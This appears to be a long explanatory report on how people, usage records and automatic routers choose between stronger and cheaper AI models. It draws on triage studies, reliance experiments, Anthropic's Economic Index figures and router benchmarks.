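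In other tests, AI models were sometimes not cautious enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that OpenAI's health feature, launched in January 2026, rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory symptoms, ChatGPT-5.5 overestimated the urgency in 5.3% of its answers and underestimated it in 4.7%.

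The respiratory test also shows how much the choice of model can matter in serious cases. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The three models come from different companies, so they aren't tiers of one product, and each percentage is based on only 50 answers. But if a user's two options really differed by 14 percentage points, as ChatGPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 did here, a 61-cent upgrade would be worth it whenever an error would cost more than about $4.

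Across the wider literature, language models are modestly more accurate than laypeople. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) found average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople, though the studies used different cases. None of the models in these comparisons is among the strongest available in December 2026, so the gap may have grown.

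Bean and colleagues' results suggest that asking a cheap model whether a problem is serious, then switching to a stronger one if it is, may not work well. When given the full scenario, the three models they tested, all from 2024, chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People using the same models chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Newer models may communicate better, but the user still decides what to tell the model and whether to follow its advice.

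### What people do when mistakes cost money

Knowing that a mistake would be serious helps only if it changes what a person does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer any question, and some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be mistaken for sensible use of a reliable tool.

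When nothing was at stake, having the AI available almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know. They declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how people with access to AI behaved with and without these payments.

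| Experiment | Requests for AI advice, out of six | Right answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder at every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Reminder, with AI advice shown automatically | Not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

The payments made people ask for less advice and answer more accurately, and the third experiment suggests that they also rejected more of the advice they saw. But they still asked for advice on most questions and rarely declined. People without AI did much better under the same payments, answering 33% of questions correctly in the first of these experiments and 27% in the other two. They also declined far more often, for example on 41% of questions in the second experiment.

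Under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first payment experiment, people with AI got 17% of the questions right, declined 2%, and got 81% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents on average, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

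Participants who had AI and payments rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, which helps to explain why they kept answering. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right should answer, because they can expect to gain 4.7 cents per question. Their answers were therefore consistent with their beliefs, but they were badly wrong about the error rate, which the previous section's experiments examined. Raising the stakes can make people more careful, but people can't learn from higher stakes alone that the AI is unreliable on a particular kind of question.

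Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people can become more selective about following AI advice when they are paid for right answers and get immediate feedback. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, with an AI assistant that gave the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In an experiment with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these participants asked the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), whereas a general distrust of AI would have made them reject more of it.

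Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the money. After a few puzzles, participants would have learned from the feedback that the assistant was unreliable, and chatbot users seldom get such a warning. Participants could also work out the answers to the puzzles by reasoning carefully, which isn't possible for a question about the colour of a football shirt. When they had to solve a puzzle without AI, the group with pay and feedback got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% for the control group. Higher stakes may therefore help most on questions that people can check themselves with effort, such as the dose calculation.

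### Rejecting AI when the decision is grave

The students in Filiz and colleagues' experiment also chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should perform the service they had rated. The researchers told them that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the human 60% of the time. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which the researchers determined by drawing a card. The payment and the odds were the same for every service, so choosing the human always reduced the expected payment by 40 cents.

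In a study by Filiz and colleagues, students rejected the algorithm 49.3% of the time for the three grave services (driving, MRI scans and criminal cases) and 29.2% of the time for dating, recipes and weather forecasts. The chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point of seriousness on the 10-point scale. The researchers had predicted that people would think harder about grave decisions and so choose the algorithm more often.

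In a real hospital, the same preference would cause ten more failures per 100 scans. But no real scan depended on the students' choices, and some may have given up 40 cents of expected payment to express a view about who should make such decisions. People can reasonably want a human to be accountable for a criminal case even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. The result also comes from only about 70 students per group, and Filiz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the seriousness of the consequences did not affect people's aversion to algorithms.

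### Using less AI or choosing better AI

People in these three experiments recognised the stakes or were told what they were, and many responded by relying less on AI. Under the common rule, they would instead keep using AI but switch to a stronger model, which none of the experiments let them do. The experiments therefore show that stakes can change people's behaviour, but not whether people would choose well from a menu of models.

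A stronger model would often have been the better choice for the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the six questions. All three were frequently right on five and failed on the sixth. Participants didn't know which model they were using, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone consulted another one. Asking a bad model less often made sense if it was the only one available, but asking a better one less often would have meant giving up many right answers.

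When people avoid AI, their risk of a mistake depends on who answers instead. A parent who phones a pharmacist about the syrup probably lowers that risk. A parent who decides that AI is too risky for medicine and works out the dose alone at three in the morning may raise it. To choose well, the parent would need to compare the error rates of the weaker model, the stronger model and the person who would otherwise answer. Someone who just uses AI less as the stakes rise never makes that comparison. If many people react this way, those most aware of the danger may be the least likely to try a stronger model.

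People also care more about both accuracy and clear explanations when the stakes are higher. Keswani and colleagues asked people how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI system, on a scale scored from 0 to 5. Ratings for high accuracy were 0.65 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, and ratings for a clear explanation were 0.80 points higher. The difference between those two increases is too small to mean much. Someone might therefore choose a reasoning mode for a serious question partly because it shows more of its working, even if they can't check that working.

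### What payments of ten cents can show

Small payments can show whether people respond to consequences at all. Ten cents changed how often people asked for advice, so their reliance on AI wasn't a fixed habit. Reminders may also matter, because payments clearly increased how many questions people declined only in the experiments that repeated the rule at every question. But those experiments also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not be the whole explanation. A chatbot normally gives no such reminder, so users have to think of the consequences themselves.

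These payments are too small to test whether people would pay for a stronger model. A right answer was worth only 20 cents more than a wrong one, so people would have been right to refuse even a perfect model at 61 cents a question. An experiment on upgrades would need larger losses for wrong answers, or a much cheaper and faster upgrade.

To imitate the stakes of a medical question, researchers could raise the penalty for a wrong answer while leaving the reward alone, and see whether people become more willing to say that they don't know. Raising both equally wouldn't be enough. If people gained $10 for a right answer and lost $10 for a wrong one, they should still answer whenever their chance of being right was above 50%, but a parent would need to be much surer than that before giving a dose.

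Real stakes also bring fear and hurry, and the harm may fall on someone else. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when AI was available. A parent with a feverish child has much more reason to be careful than someone playing for 10 cents, but may also feel too rushed to check the sum or wait for a slower model.

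## Usage records of which models people choose

Chatbot companies know which model answered each request, so their records show what people pick when they have a real choice of models. None of the experiments on stakes gave people that choice. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they don't show how a weaker or stronger model would have answered the same request.

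### Who uses the strongest Claude model

For the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from February 5 to 12. They came from its chatbot, Claude.ai, and its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Claude classified the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), describes this method.

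To estimate the value of the work, Anthropic matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and assigned each task the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. A student who asks Claude to debug a program is therefore counted at a programmer's wage. The average on Claude.ai was $47.90 an hour.

Paying subscribers could choose between Haiku, Sonnet (the default) and Opus (the strongest). They used Opus for 51% of their tasks overall, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks, and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic concludes that users broadly match the model to the task, but the match is loose. If computing and educational tasks were equally common, guessing which of the two a subscriber was doing from whether they used Opus would be right 55% of the time.

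The link with pay is also weak. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 in the task's hourly wage. Even two tasks whose wages differ by $100 an hour would therefore differ by only 15 points in Opus share. Among API users, the share rose by 2.8 points per $10, or 28 points for the same wage gap.

Even the 1.5 points may overstate how much subscribers respond to the value of a task. In the same analysis, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. Both shares are far below the 55% and 45% for paid accounts, so they probably include free users, who couldn't select Opus. If so, part of the link with wages may reflect who pays for a subscription. The 22-point gap between developers and tutors is also much larger than their difference in pay would predict. At 1.5 points per $10 of hourly wage, it would take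 a difference of almost $150 an hour. Something else about programming must lead people to use Opus, perhaps that programmers soon find out when their code doesn't run.

### How much wages should matter

A weak link with wages doesn't show that people choose badly. Suppose the only harm from an error is the time it takes to fix, and the user's time is worth the wage for the task. A higher wage then makes errors more expensive, but it makes waiting for the stronger model more expensive too. Dividing both sides of the break-even rule by the wage gives

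error reduction × repair time > (extra price ÷ wage) + extra wait.

In the earlier example, the stronger model prevented two errors per hundred answers but cost 5 cents more and took a minute longer per answer. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the upgrade is worthwhile when an error would take more than about 57 minutes to fix. At $70 an hour, the threshold is 52 minutes, so a perfect chooser would treat the two tasks almost alike.

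Wages matter more when nobody has to wait. Without the extra minute of waiting, the thresholds fall to 7.5 minutes at $20 an hour and about 2 minutes at $70. Many API users run Claude in software that works unattended, which may be one reason their choice of model follows wages more closely. Anthropic suggests that people who build such software have more reason to switch between models.

A worker's wage is a poor measure of the stakes when an error does harm beyond lost time. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour in Anthropic's data. A care worker earns far less, but giving a client the wrong tablets can do much more damage than writing a weak slogan. Wages also tend to rise with the difficulty of the work, so usage records could look much the same whether a person chose Opus only for hard tasks or only for important ones.

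The figures would look the same if nobody switched models, with 55% of programmers and 45% of students using Opus for everything and the rest never using it. Anthropic suggests that technical users may notice that Opus does better, that educational tasks may already be easy for Sonnet, or that students may be more careful with their usage limits. Comparing the same person's choices on different tasks would help to separate these explanations.

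### Extended thinking and tokens

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic looked at reasoning effort as well as model tier. It divided work-related conversations into thirds by the wage of the matching occupation. Users had turned on extended thinking, which lets Claude reason at greater length before it answers, only slightly more often in the top third (34% of conversations) than in the bottom third (31%).

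The amount of computation differed much more. A typical conversation in the top third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom third. Most of that difference can arise without any decision to use more effort, because conversations in the top third had 1.53 times as many turns and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, for a combined factor of 2.05.

The number of tokens used also depends heavily on what Claude is producing. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Anthropic calculates that these differences in the type of output account for about 44% of the link between wages and token use.

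Tasks with high stakes can use few tokens. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour, compared with $24 for statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about one twentieth as many tokens. A mistake about medicine can cause serious harm, but many of these questions, like the one about the child's syrup, have short answers, so the low token count doesn't mean Claude used too few. Anthropic also didn't adjust the counts for the model used, so a thousand tokens from Haiku count the same as a thousand from Opus.

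### Comparing the two editions

The Opus shares in the two editions cover different user groups and products. In the table, Cowork is Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, and Claude Code is its programming tool.

| Edition | What Anthropic counted | Opus share |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude.ai, paid accounts | 51% |
| March | Claude.ai, software developers' tasks | 34% |
| March | Claude.ai, tutors' tasks | 12% |
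| June | Chat and Cowork | 10% |
| June | Claude Code | 54% |

The June figure of 10% for chat and Cowork isn't limited to paid accounts, so comparing it with the earlier 51% doesn't show that people abandoned Opus within a few months. The 54% for Claude Code isn't evidence that programmers choose more carefully than other people, since they may have different plans and defaults.

The June edition seems to be the latest, because Anthropic's dashboard for the Index lists its last update as June 26, 2026. Other companies don't appear to publish model choice by task. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 and breaks them down by categories such as topic, region and age. It also gives the share of work-related messages on each plan, which OpenAI says gives a sense of "what models people look to for work". But a plan determines only which models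 are available, so a Plus subscriber's question about a contract might have gone to Instant or to High.

Total usage figures are even less informative. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API rose 320-fold in a year. The total would rise whether organisations sent more requests, let the models reason for longer, or moved the right tasks to reasoning models.

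### Stakes outside paid work

Figures based on wages don't suit personal questions like the parent's about syrup. Anthropic's analysis of tokens and extended thinking covered only work-related conversations, so it excluded such questions. The March analysis of model choice might have matched the syrup question to a pharmacist's task and counted it as well-paid work. Personal use is common, making up 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February. In the June data, it rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more investment advice.

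A Stanford University team rated stakes directly in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), sorting about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations into four levels. The team rated 20% of tasks as "ephemeral", the lowest level, and 24% as "operational", meaning they have moderate stakes and are at least partly reversible. Another 44% were "consequential", meaning they affect outsiders, are hard to undo or have a large internal impact. The remaining 12% were "high-stakes", meaning they are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal effects. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

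Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* summarises this as over half of Claude conversations involving consequential tasks, but the true share is probably lower. The percentages for the four levels add up to 100%, even though the Stanford team found that 34% of conversations contained no task to act on. If the percentages exclude those conversations, consequential and high-stakes tasks made up about 37% of all conversations.

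Claude rated the conversations, and nobody could check its labels against them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if a question requires one, even with little evidence. Claude might rate the dose question as high-stakes or take it for homework, depending on how the parent worded it.

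The Stanford researchers studied what work people bring to Claude, which parts they keep for themselves and where the collaboration breaks down, but not which model people chose. Combining their ratings with a record of the model used would test the common rule far better than wages can, especially if researchers could follow the same users from trivial tasks to serious ones.

Other records confirm that people ask about serious personal matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from about 639,000 users and found that roughly 6% were asking what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 27% asked about health and 11% about money. The high-stakes questions included medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. The 6% excludes requests for objective information, such as a parent asking only how many millilitres of a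 medicine to give.

Some of these people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. They are probably less likely to pay for a subscription, and people on Claude's free plan can't select Opus even when they recognize that the stakes are high. The figures for paid accounts therefore leave out some of the people with the most to lose from a wrong answer. The figures also come from an unusual group of users. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, while only 4% of American workers have jobs in that field.

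### Defaults, limits and habit

Many people never deliberately choose a model. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that only a small fraction of users regularly turned on reasoning modes. When GPT-5 replaced the old menu in August 2025, the share of users who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free ChatGPT users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025).

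A person in distress who leaves the default settings alone could get a great deal of reasoning or none, depending on the model. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how models reply to people who mention suicidal thoughts and turn down a suggestion to seek help, and it reports how often each model reasoned by default. ChatGPT's default model reasoned in 3 of 2,048 replies, while four other OpenAI models did so every time. Kimi K3 reasoned in 38% of replies and Claude Sonnet 5 in 75%. When they did reason, Kimi K3 used a median of 1,187 tokens and Claude Sonnet 5 used 48. The researchers appear to have reached the models through a service for developers, so the defaults in the companies' own apps may differ.

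Opus wasn't the default on Claude.ai in February, so subscribers who used it must have selected it at some point. They may not have chosen it for the task at hand, because a person can pick Opus for one difficult problem and then keep using it. Conversely, usage limits may lead a subscriber to send even a serious question to Sonnet to save Opus for work.

Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The advantage was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. So experienced users did better for some reason other than choosing different models. They may write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

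### People who use several models

For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea to keep a diary of their AI use for four days, then interviewed them. The participants were 23 to 29 years old, and six were graduate students. All regularly used at least two AI services and had experience combining them. Their 129 diary entries recorded which model they used and why. Because the group was small and experienced, the study can show how some people choose, but not how common their habits are.

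Three participants matched the model to the difficulty of the task. One of them used Gemini's Thinking mode for work that needed logic, then switched to Fast to change a single word in the result. He compared the switch to giving a trivial job to someone of lower rank. The companies' help pages recommend a similar approach to choosing a model.

Three participants, including two of those, kept separate models for personal life and work. They usually saved the stronger one for work, where they wanted more reliable answers. One, a computer science student, applied the break-even rule to his own time. He used the strongest model he could get for work because the time he would lose fixing a cheaper model's errors was worth more than the tokens. But he used Gemini's fast mode for "casual queries like pharmacy recommendations or vehicle maintenance". He may have meant only low-risk questions, such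 as which pharmacy to visit. If he meant which medicine to take or how to service his brakes, he was using a weaker model for questions about his safety than for his code.

*From Perception to Action* (2026) describes a five-day field trial in which 11 people used a chatbot with a lighter, energy-saving mode. They often chose that mode for tasks that weren't critical. The interface presented the choice as a way to save energy, so people may have had a reason to switch that they wouldn't have with an ordinary menu.

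When an answer had to be reliable, four of Pyo and colleagues' participants checked it with another company's model. They usually pasted the answer in and asked for an opinion. One had Gemini look for evidence supporting ChatGPT's answer, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct.

Such a check helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model is wrong 4% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the second model catches half of those errors. Then 2% of the answers are wrong and unnoticed, the same as if the user had asked the stronger model without checking its answers. In Barres and colleagues' office tests, however, four of five reviewing models flagged only 22% to 38% of failed runs. At those rates, between 2.5% and 3.1% of the answers would be wrong and unnoticed. The user must also decide which model is right when they disagree.

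Checking is most useful to people who don't know in advance which model to trust. *LLMartini* (2025), a study of a tool for comparing models side by side, reports that ordinary users typically can't tell beforehand which model suits a problem. In the study, 63% of participants thought comparing three to five models was enough. Some were more inclined to accept an answer containing something surprising, because it made the model seem more thorough. Such a detail may be a useful point the other models missed, or it may be invented.

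Other participants in Pyo and colleagues' study chose a model because it was familiar. Four sometimes stayed with one that already had their background information because a better answer wasn't worth the effort of explaining everything again. A wildlife photographer kept using Gemini for his hobby because it already had the information that he was "crazy about birds". For a medical question, a chatbot that has stored a child's weight and allergies may give a safer answer than a stronger model that hasn't, if those details are correct.

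First impressions and reputation also mattered. One participant had trusted Claude with writing ever since finding its style calmer than ChatGPT's. Another followed experts' recommendations on LinkedIn, and the computer science student switched whenever a new model scored higher on software benchmarks such as SWE-bench. High scores on those benchmarks are a good reason to use a model for programming, but they are little help in choosing one for medical questions.

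Three participants sometimes blamed their own prompt when an answer disappointed them. They rewrote the request or added examples and tried the same model again. This often makes sense, because any model can give a bad answer to a vague question. But someone who always blames the prompt will rarely try a stronger model, and so won't find out which tasks the first one can't do.

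## Benchmark tests of automatic routers

A router's developers can give thousands of questions to every model and grade all the answers, which provides far more evidence than any user has. Tests of routers therefore show how well software with that evidence can tell from a request which model the request needs.

### How a router picks a model

Most routers work in two stages, according to *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A *predictor* estimates each model's chance of answering the question correctly, and a *selector* then picks the model with the best score.

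The predictor needs a large set of past questions and a record of which models got each one right. Software turns every question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. One of the simplest predictors, *k-nearest neighbours*, finds the past questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's and counts how often each model got them right. If a weak model answered 19 of the 20 closest questions correctly, its estimated chance of getting the new one right is 95%. More complex predictors use a neural network trained to make these estimates.

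A selector that looked only at the chance of success would mostly pick expensive models. Many routers therefore subtract a penalty for cost. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the router picks the model with the highest value of

q − λc,

where q is the predicted chance of a correct answer, c is the predicted cost and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Raising λ moves more questions to cheaper models.

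This is the break-even rule in another form, because 1/λ is the loss the router assigns to a wrong answer. If λ is 0.2 per dollar, every error counts as $5. Suppose the upgrade costs 61 cents, including the user's time. On the logic puzzle, the stronger model raises the chance of success by 0.40 and the penalty by 0.12 (0.2 × 0.61), so the router picks it. On the dose question, it raises the chance of success by only 0.001, so the router picks the weaker model. To reverse that choice, the operator would have to lower λ until every error counted as at least $610. The router would then use the stronger model even for trivial questions, as long as doing so prevented at least one error per thousand. Setting λ separately for each request would solve this, but someone would have to specify the stakes each time.

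### What a router has to beat

A router is worth having only if it does better than one good model used for everything. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare routers with the model that has the highest average accuracy, which they can identify only after seeing all the results.

Comparing a router with random assignment shows whether it gains anything by reading the questions. Suppose a cheap model gets 80% of questions right at $1 per thousand, and a strong one gets 90% right at $21 per thousand. Choosing between them by coin toss would average 85% accuracy at $11 per thousand. If reading the questions helps, a router should get more than 85% right at the same cost.

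An oracle router gets a question right whenever any model does. Its score is an upper limit for real routers, but it can be far above anything they could reach. If two models guess independently on true-or-false questions, each is right half the time, but at least one is right 75% of the time. The oracle therefore scores 75%, even though the question contains nothing a router could use to pick the right guess. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates the oracle's gain from the gain possible using only what a router can see before any model answers.

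### Small gains over one good model

Li and colleagues tested routers on 33 models and 21 datasets in two comparisons. One used 20 small models of similar size, and the other used 13 flagship models that varied widely in price. With the small models, the leading routers had similar accuracy, well below the oracle's. On the 410 questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, two of the best routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time.

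With the flagship models, the best router was at most 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, and the largest cost saving at the same accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own list of models rather than the 13 in the study. The best router, Avengers-Pro, was built by a team that included several of the benchmark's authors.

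Most of these tests also ignore waiting time. Li and colleagues estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost on a customer service test took 262 and 32 seconds. At $33.54 an hour, that 230-second difference is worth about $2.14 to someone who has to wait, which could outweigh a saving of a few cents on the model.

Lu and colleagues ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points, and the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, which only looks up similar questions, did about as well as any other method.

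One proposed explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good in general. On questions that few models could answer, the routers chose much the same models as on other questions, usually the one with the best overall record, even though the correct answers were spread more evenly across the models. These questions accounted for 53% to 81% of the accuracy gap, depending on the benchmark, between the routers and an oracle that always picks the best model for each question. Two good routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of questions and still have nearly equal accuracy, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between them.

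Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger model to produce the embeddings, and trained that model specifically for routing. Together these changes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers, which were still 13.3 points below the oracle. About 93% of that gap remained when they judged each model by the majority of ten attempts, so it wasn't mainly due to luck in single answers.

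Shihab and colleagues got a similar result with eight small open models. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks, but the best router given only the question recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that difference. They point out that a router's failure doesn't prove that the question lacks the necessary information, since a better method might extract it. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router part of a model's attempt before it chooses a model.

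Choosing between one company's models is easier in one respect. Much of the gap between routers and the oracle comes from questions that only a generally weaker model got right, and a Claude user seldom needs to worry that Haiku will succeed where Opus fails. The user's problem is closer to deciding when a strong model is worth its price, which is the decision most commercial routers are designed to make.

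### Commercial routers against random choice

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues sent 800 benchmark questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. They recorded which model each router picked, then ran that model themselves to measure accuracy and cost the same way for every router. For comparison, they assigned questions at random to Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 at high effort, in the proportion that matched the router's total cost.

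The last column of the table shows how closely the strength of the chosen model followed the difficulty of the question, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0.20 means that when two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different strength, the harder one went to the stronger model 60% of the time.

| Router | Settings | Accuracy compared with random choice (points) | Link with difficulty |
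|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 6 | −8.8 to −2.0 | −0.16 to 0.08 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −8.4 and −2.2 | 0.10 and 0.18 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −8.8 and −4.1 | 0.07 and −0.12 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.8 and −1.4 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 | 0.05 |

No setting beat random choice, and 13 of the 14 were significantly worse. The exception was vLLM's router, which the team had set up using its own training questions. Only Orca was more than 10 points worse than random choice, although the abstract reports a gap that large for "some" routers.

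A random mix that sent nearly every question to Gemini 3.7 Flash got 81.2% right and cost $10 per thousand questions. None of the 14 settings was more accurate, although all but one cost more, up to about $120 per thousand.

OpenRouter's results also give some evidence about users, because its router picks models based on which ones OpenRouter's customers called most often for that kind of task in the previous week. This method was 2.0 to 8.8 points less accurate than random choice at the same cost. But many of those customers are probably software developers, and a model's popularity can reflect speed, habit or features that the benchmarks didn't test.

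Wang and colleagues gave random choice an advantage by picking its pair of models after seeing how 26 models had scored. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also less than two weeks old when they tested the routers, and some routers didn't offer it yet. The result held when the team restricted random choice to models that each router could use, but they still picked the pair with hindsight. The test therefore mainly shows that the routers chose from poor lists of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so even a very good router would have had little to gain by choosing between them.

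All six authors work at Fastino Labs, and their paper presents its own router, so they may have an interest in showing that rival products do badly. But their own router didn't beat random choice either. It was 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate, a difference they attribute to noise.

### Four patterns, and why the usual score rewards three of them

Researchers usually score a router by its accuracy for a given total cost. Wang and colleagues found four patterns in the commercial routers, and argue that this score encourages the first three.

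They call the first *difficulty blindness*. No router's choices had a correlation with difficulty above 0.20. The usual score does little to reward routers for tracking difficulty more closely, because a strong model gains most on moderately hard questions and little on those that nearly every model fails.

*Length reversal* is when routers send questions with short answers to expensive models, even though questions with long answers tend to be harder. This happened in five of the 14 settings. A short answer from an expensive model costs little but adds as much to the accuracy score as a long one. In one test, Wang and colleagues sent a fifth of the questions to Opus 5 and the rest to a much weaker model. Accuracy was only 1.6 points lower when Opus 5 got the fifth with the shortest answers than when it got the hardest fifth, and the cost was 1.5% as high.

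They call this "accuracy hacking" and propose charging a router the model's average cost per answer instead. For users, though, the pattern isn't clearly a fault, because if two upgrades prevent equally many errors, the cheaper one is better value. The dose question needs only a line of arithmetic in reply, so it is among the cheapest to send to a strong model.

*Semantic matching* means identifying a question's type and sending nearly all questions of that type to one model. A benchmark usually combines several sources, some harder than others, so a router can score well by recognising the source without assessing the individual question. This can fail on new questions. A router trained on competition mathematics may send even a trivial sum to the strongest model, while one trained on school exercises may send every sum to the weakest. The model chosen for the dose question could then depend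 on which exercises the developers happened to collect.

The last pattern, *roster suboptimality*, is a poor list of models to choose from, and the usual score penalises it. Companies may offer long lists because they expect mid-priced models to fill a gap or different models to excel at different subjects. Wang and colleagues found little support for either idea. Even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, a router with the best two models was always within 1 point of the accuracy of one with the best list of any length. Specialisation mattered more among Li and colleagues' small models, where one model led in mathematics and another in programming.

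Saving the strong model for the hardest questions can work worse than choosing at random, according to one of Wang and colleagues' side tests. They paired Opus 5 with a weak model, gpt-oss-20b at low effort, and simulated a router that knew exactly how hard each question was and sent the hardest ones to Opus 5. At the same cost, this router was 1.9 to 6.4 points less accurate than random choice. The hardest questions tended to need the longest answers, so the budget covered fewer of them, and Opus 5 got many of those wrong anyway.

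### Letting a model set its own effort

Sun and colleagues tested whether models could choose their own reasoning effort. For each task, they told the model to pick the lowest level that it estimated would be enough to solve it. They explained in the instructions that longer thinking takes more time and costs more money, and that it often determines whether a model solves a hard task but doesn't help with an easy one. AI companies give their users similar advice.

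This self-routing had no consistent advantage over assigning effort levels at random. In one of the better results, Kimi K3 completed 79.5% of software repairs, the same share as with random assignment, at 3.1% lower cost. Asking the models to choose cost only about $44 for 12,026 choices. The models were bad at predicting what they would need, at least when predicting at a low effort level. Each agentic task was run only once per level, so the tests could have missed a small advantage.

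### Laddering and the value of a second attempt

Laddering did much better in a simulation by Sun and colleagues. This policy starts at a model's lowest reasoning level and tries again at its highest only if the first attempt fails the benchmark's own check. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with Extra High alone to 88.6%, and cost 17.4% less. Counting the user's waiting time increased the saving to 26.3%.

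The higher success rate follows partly from how laddering works. It keeps every success at the lowest level and adds every success at the highest, so in this simulation it could never do worse than the highest level alone. On Terminal-Bench, laddering solved 78 of 88 tasks, while the highest level alone solved 73. The setting named High, which solved 76 of 89 tasks, would have been slightly harder to beat.

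A fairer comparison gives both policies a second attempt when the first fails. Sun and colleagues made this comparison using published runs on DeepSWE, the set of 113 long software tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then Low | Low, then Extra High | Extra High, then Extra High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
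| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

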